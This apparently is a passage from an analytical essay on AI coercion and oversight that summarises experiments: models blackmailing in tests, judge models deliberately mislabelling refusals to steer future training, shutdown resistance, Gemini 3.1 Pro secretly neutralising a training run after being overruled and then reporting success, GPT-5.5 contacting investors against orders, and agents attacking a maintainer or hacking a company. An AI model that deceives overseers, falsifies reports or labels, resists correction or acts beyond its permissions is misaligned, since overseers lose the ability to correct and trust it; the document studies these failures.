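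Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail gives a large role to fiction. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first considered whether some part of Claude 4's later training had rewarded such behaviour, but found that reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, tended to make the model behave better. They now mainly blame gaps in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and included hardly any cases where the model could use tools. In their view, when the model faced an unfamiliar dilemma, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from human text about how an AI in such a story behaves.

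One test of this explanation changed only the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved quite often when the prompt called it Claude, but much more often when the prompt gave it a random name. The goal and the opportunity were the same, so instrumental reasoning alone doesn't predict the difference.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, but a large enough set of documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. This is good evidence that a model's expectations about AI characters affect what it does. It is weaker evidence that science fiction caused the original behaviour, because learning good principles could reduce blackmail whatever its cause.

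According to The Next Web (2026), the test resembled familiar stories and the model continued the pattern, so there is no need to suppose that it had goals. But the model could have been imitating a story and pursuing a goal at once. Machines in stories often reason carefully about how to avoid being shut down, and a model that imitates one may reproduce that reasoning along with the threat. Although the supervisor receives the same email either way, the difference matters for prevention, because better stories might help with an imitator but do less about a system that has a settled goal of its own.

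### When only the consequence changes

An experiment in Lynch, Hughes and colleagues' *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* separates these explanations more clearly. The models had to judge transcripts in which another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused an instruction on ethical grounds. It declined to help with experiments meant to distress AI systems in some transcripts and with mass surveillance in others. The models had to decide only whether it had followed its instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

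One version of the prompt stated that Anthropic would use the "non-compliant" label to discourage similar behaviour in future models. A second version stated that Anthropic would use the "compliant" label that way, and a third left out the consequence. Each model made 90 judgements per version.

| Judge | Wrong labels when the correct label would discourage refusals | Wrong labels when the wrong label would be penalised instead |
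|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

Mythos Preview was wrong 27.8 per cent of the time when no consequence was stated. The transcripts and correct answers were the same in every version, so a model that had only misunderstood the task should have made about as many mistakes in each. The large differences suggest that the models chose the label partly for its effect on later training. They sometimes stated this explicitly in their written reasoning.

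This resembles the bias towards keeping one's goals that Bostrom and Gallow discuss, though the models protected the behaviour of future systems, and not always their own. It is also resistance to people, because people use the label to learn what a model did and decide how to retrain it. If the label is false, they still have authority over training but base their decisions on wrong information.

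A stricter definition of "compliant" reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7 per cent. In most cases the model then gave no valid label, usually because it refused to choose one. Refusing threatens oversight much less than mislabelling does, because the people running the system can see it. When Lynch and colleagues added an official option to decline, Claude models mostly took it, but several still sometimes gave the wrong label, and Sonnet 4.6 did so in 26.7 per cent of cases.

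Judges from four other developers gave wrong labels in only 1 to 14 per cent of cases when the correct label would discourage refusals. This doesn't show that they are more trustworthy in general, because Lynch and colleagues chose a Claude model's refusals on subjects that Claude models tend to care about. Other models might distort their labels to protect something else.

### Suspecting a test

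A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual, or might treat the obstacle as a puzzle it is supposed to solve. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found the second pattern in Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 33 per cent of the runs where it failed to comply at once, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. The share was 89 per cent among failures that followed an advance warning. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room where a voice warns a player that taking the key will end the game early, and the player might reasonably assume the warning is part of the game.

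Given these figures, the shutdown test is a poor guide to what Gemini would do if it believed the shutdown was real. The figures don't show that suspicion caused the resistance, because they cover only runs in which Gemini resisted, and it may have been just as suspicious when it complied. Researchers can compare the two kinds of run if they record suspicion in every run, as Lynch and colleagues did in a later experiment on sabotage. They will still miss any suspicion the model doesn't write down.

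The evidence supports different explanations for different cases. Unclear priorities and reasoning from an assigned task explain most of the resistance to shutdown. Gaps in training and imitation of stories explain much of the blackmail. The judging experiment is the clearest sign of models acting on consequences that nobody asked them to consider. Predicting how a new model will behave therefore requires more than one kind of test.

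### Newer models and an operator who says no

Anthropic's public account, also called *Teaching Claude why*, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the original test. But a perfect score can be misleading. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero after Anthropic trained it on invented dilemmas much like the test, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations unlike its training. Later models may also have read about the scenario, which is now famous.

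Lynch and colleagues therefore looked for new failures in models available by summer 2026. One of their simulations bears closely on what a model does after someone overrules it. In it, the model works as a research agent for a team that plans to train certain features out of another AI system. The model's records show that it has objected repeatedly, and that the project lead, Maya, has made a final decision and restricted where it can post messages.

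In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that Maya would restart the training if it cancelled it openly. So it secretly altered the training to have no effect, then reported that everything had gone well. It admitted what it had done only when Maya asked direct questions before release.

Lynch and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times on each of 12 models, and another model classified the results.

| Model | Runs with a hidden intervention | Runs with an open intervention only |
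|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 each |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 each |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 |

In an open intervention, the model blocked or changed the run without permission but told the team. This still overrides Maya's decision, although she can reverse it once she knows. She has no chance to reverse a hidden intervention, which makes it capture under Clark's test.

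The table covers too few runs to rank the models. Five interventions in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 11 to 47 per cent. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that would produce failures and refined this one mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the rates don't measure how often models would sabotage ordinary work. But the simulation shows that several companies' models will sometimes impose their own decision after a person has clearly overruled them.

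Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. It hid an intervention in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so suspicion made little visible difference, though the groups are too small to rule out an effect.

Models also acted against a user who was apparently committing fraud. In another simulation, the founder of a failing company uses an agent to hide a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 found evidence of the fraud and passed it to a lawyer. The founder told it to stop taking actions, but it later warned investors while he was away. Lynch and colleagues think it should only have refused to help any further, since a model that acts alone may be wrong about who is guilty.

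None of these agents threatened the person in charge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a continuing role in Maya's project and could read her messages, so it had some of what coercive control requires. But it deceived her rather than giving her reason to fear overruling it. Deception was probably more useful in this case, because a threat would have alerted her that something was wrong.

In a different simulation, the coercer was human. Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help its user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. Because the model was obeying its user and the target was a third party, tests that measure only whether a model accepts its user's instructions would miss this kind of harm.

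### Refusing an agent in real life

In February 2026, a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, rejected a change that an AI agent proposed. Lynch and colleagues recount that the agent then published a personal attack on him to coerce him into reversing his decision. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives an AI model broad permissions and tools for personal use.

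The maintainer was entitled to reject the change, so harming his reputation for doing so was wrongful under Wertheimer's moral baseline. It is less clear whether the post was a threat, because the harm had already happened when he read it. The post would put conditional pressure on him only if he expected the agent to withdraw it once he changed his mind, or to publish more if he kept refusing. Without that expectation, the post is closer to revenge, though it might still frighten other maintainers who have to decide whether to accept an agent's work.

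The case falls well short of coercive control. The agent could damage the maintainer's reputation but could not isolate him or stop him from ignoring it, and one post is not a sustained pattern. An agent that kept submitting changes, watched his decisions and attacked him after each rejection would meet more of the requirements.

Responsibility depends on what the agent's owner told it to do. Lynch and colleagues call the agent autonomous, but an agent can write a post without anyone's approval and still be following a general instruction to fight for its work. If the owner gave such an instruction, the case mainly shows that people can use agents to harass others with little effort. If the owner told the agent only to contribute code, the case is much stronger evidence that a model will turn to coercion by itself when someone refuses it.

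A 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, seems to have involved no such pressure on a person. According to *Peer preservation in LLMs*, OpenAI's internal agents hacked the company. They had formed an unauthorised group by building a message board, and they took unauthorised actions to help one another.

The agents bypassed people instead of coercing them, and they could break into a computer system without knowing what anyone feared. Of the requirements for coercive control, the attack mainly provided potential leverage, since someone with access to a company's systems can find secrets or interrupt services that people depend on. An agent that wanted something from the staff could have used that access to threaten them.
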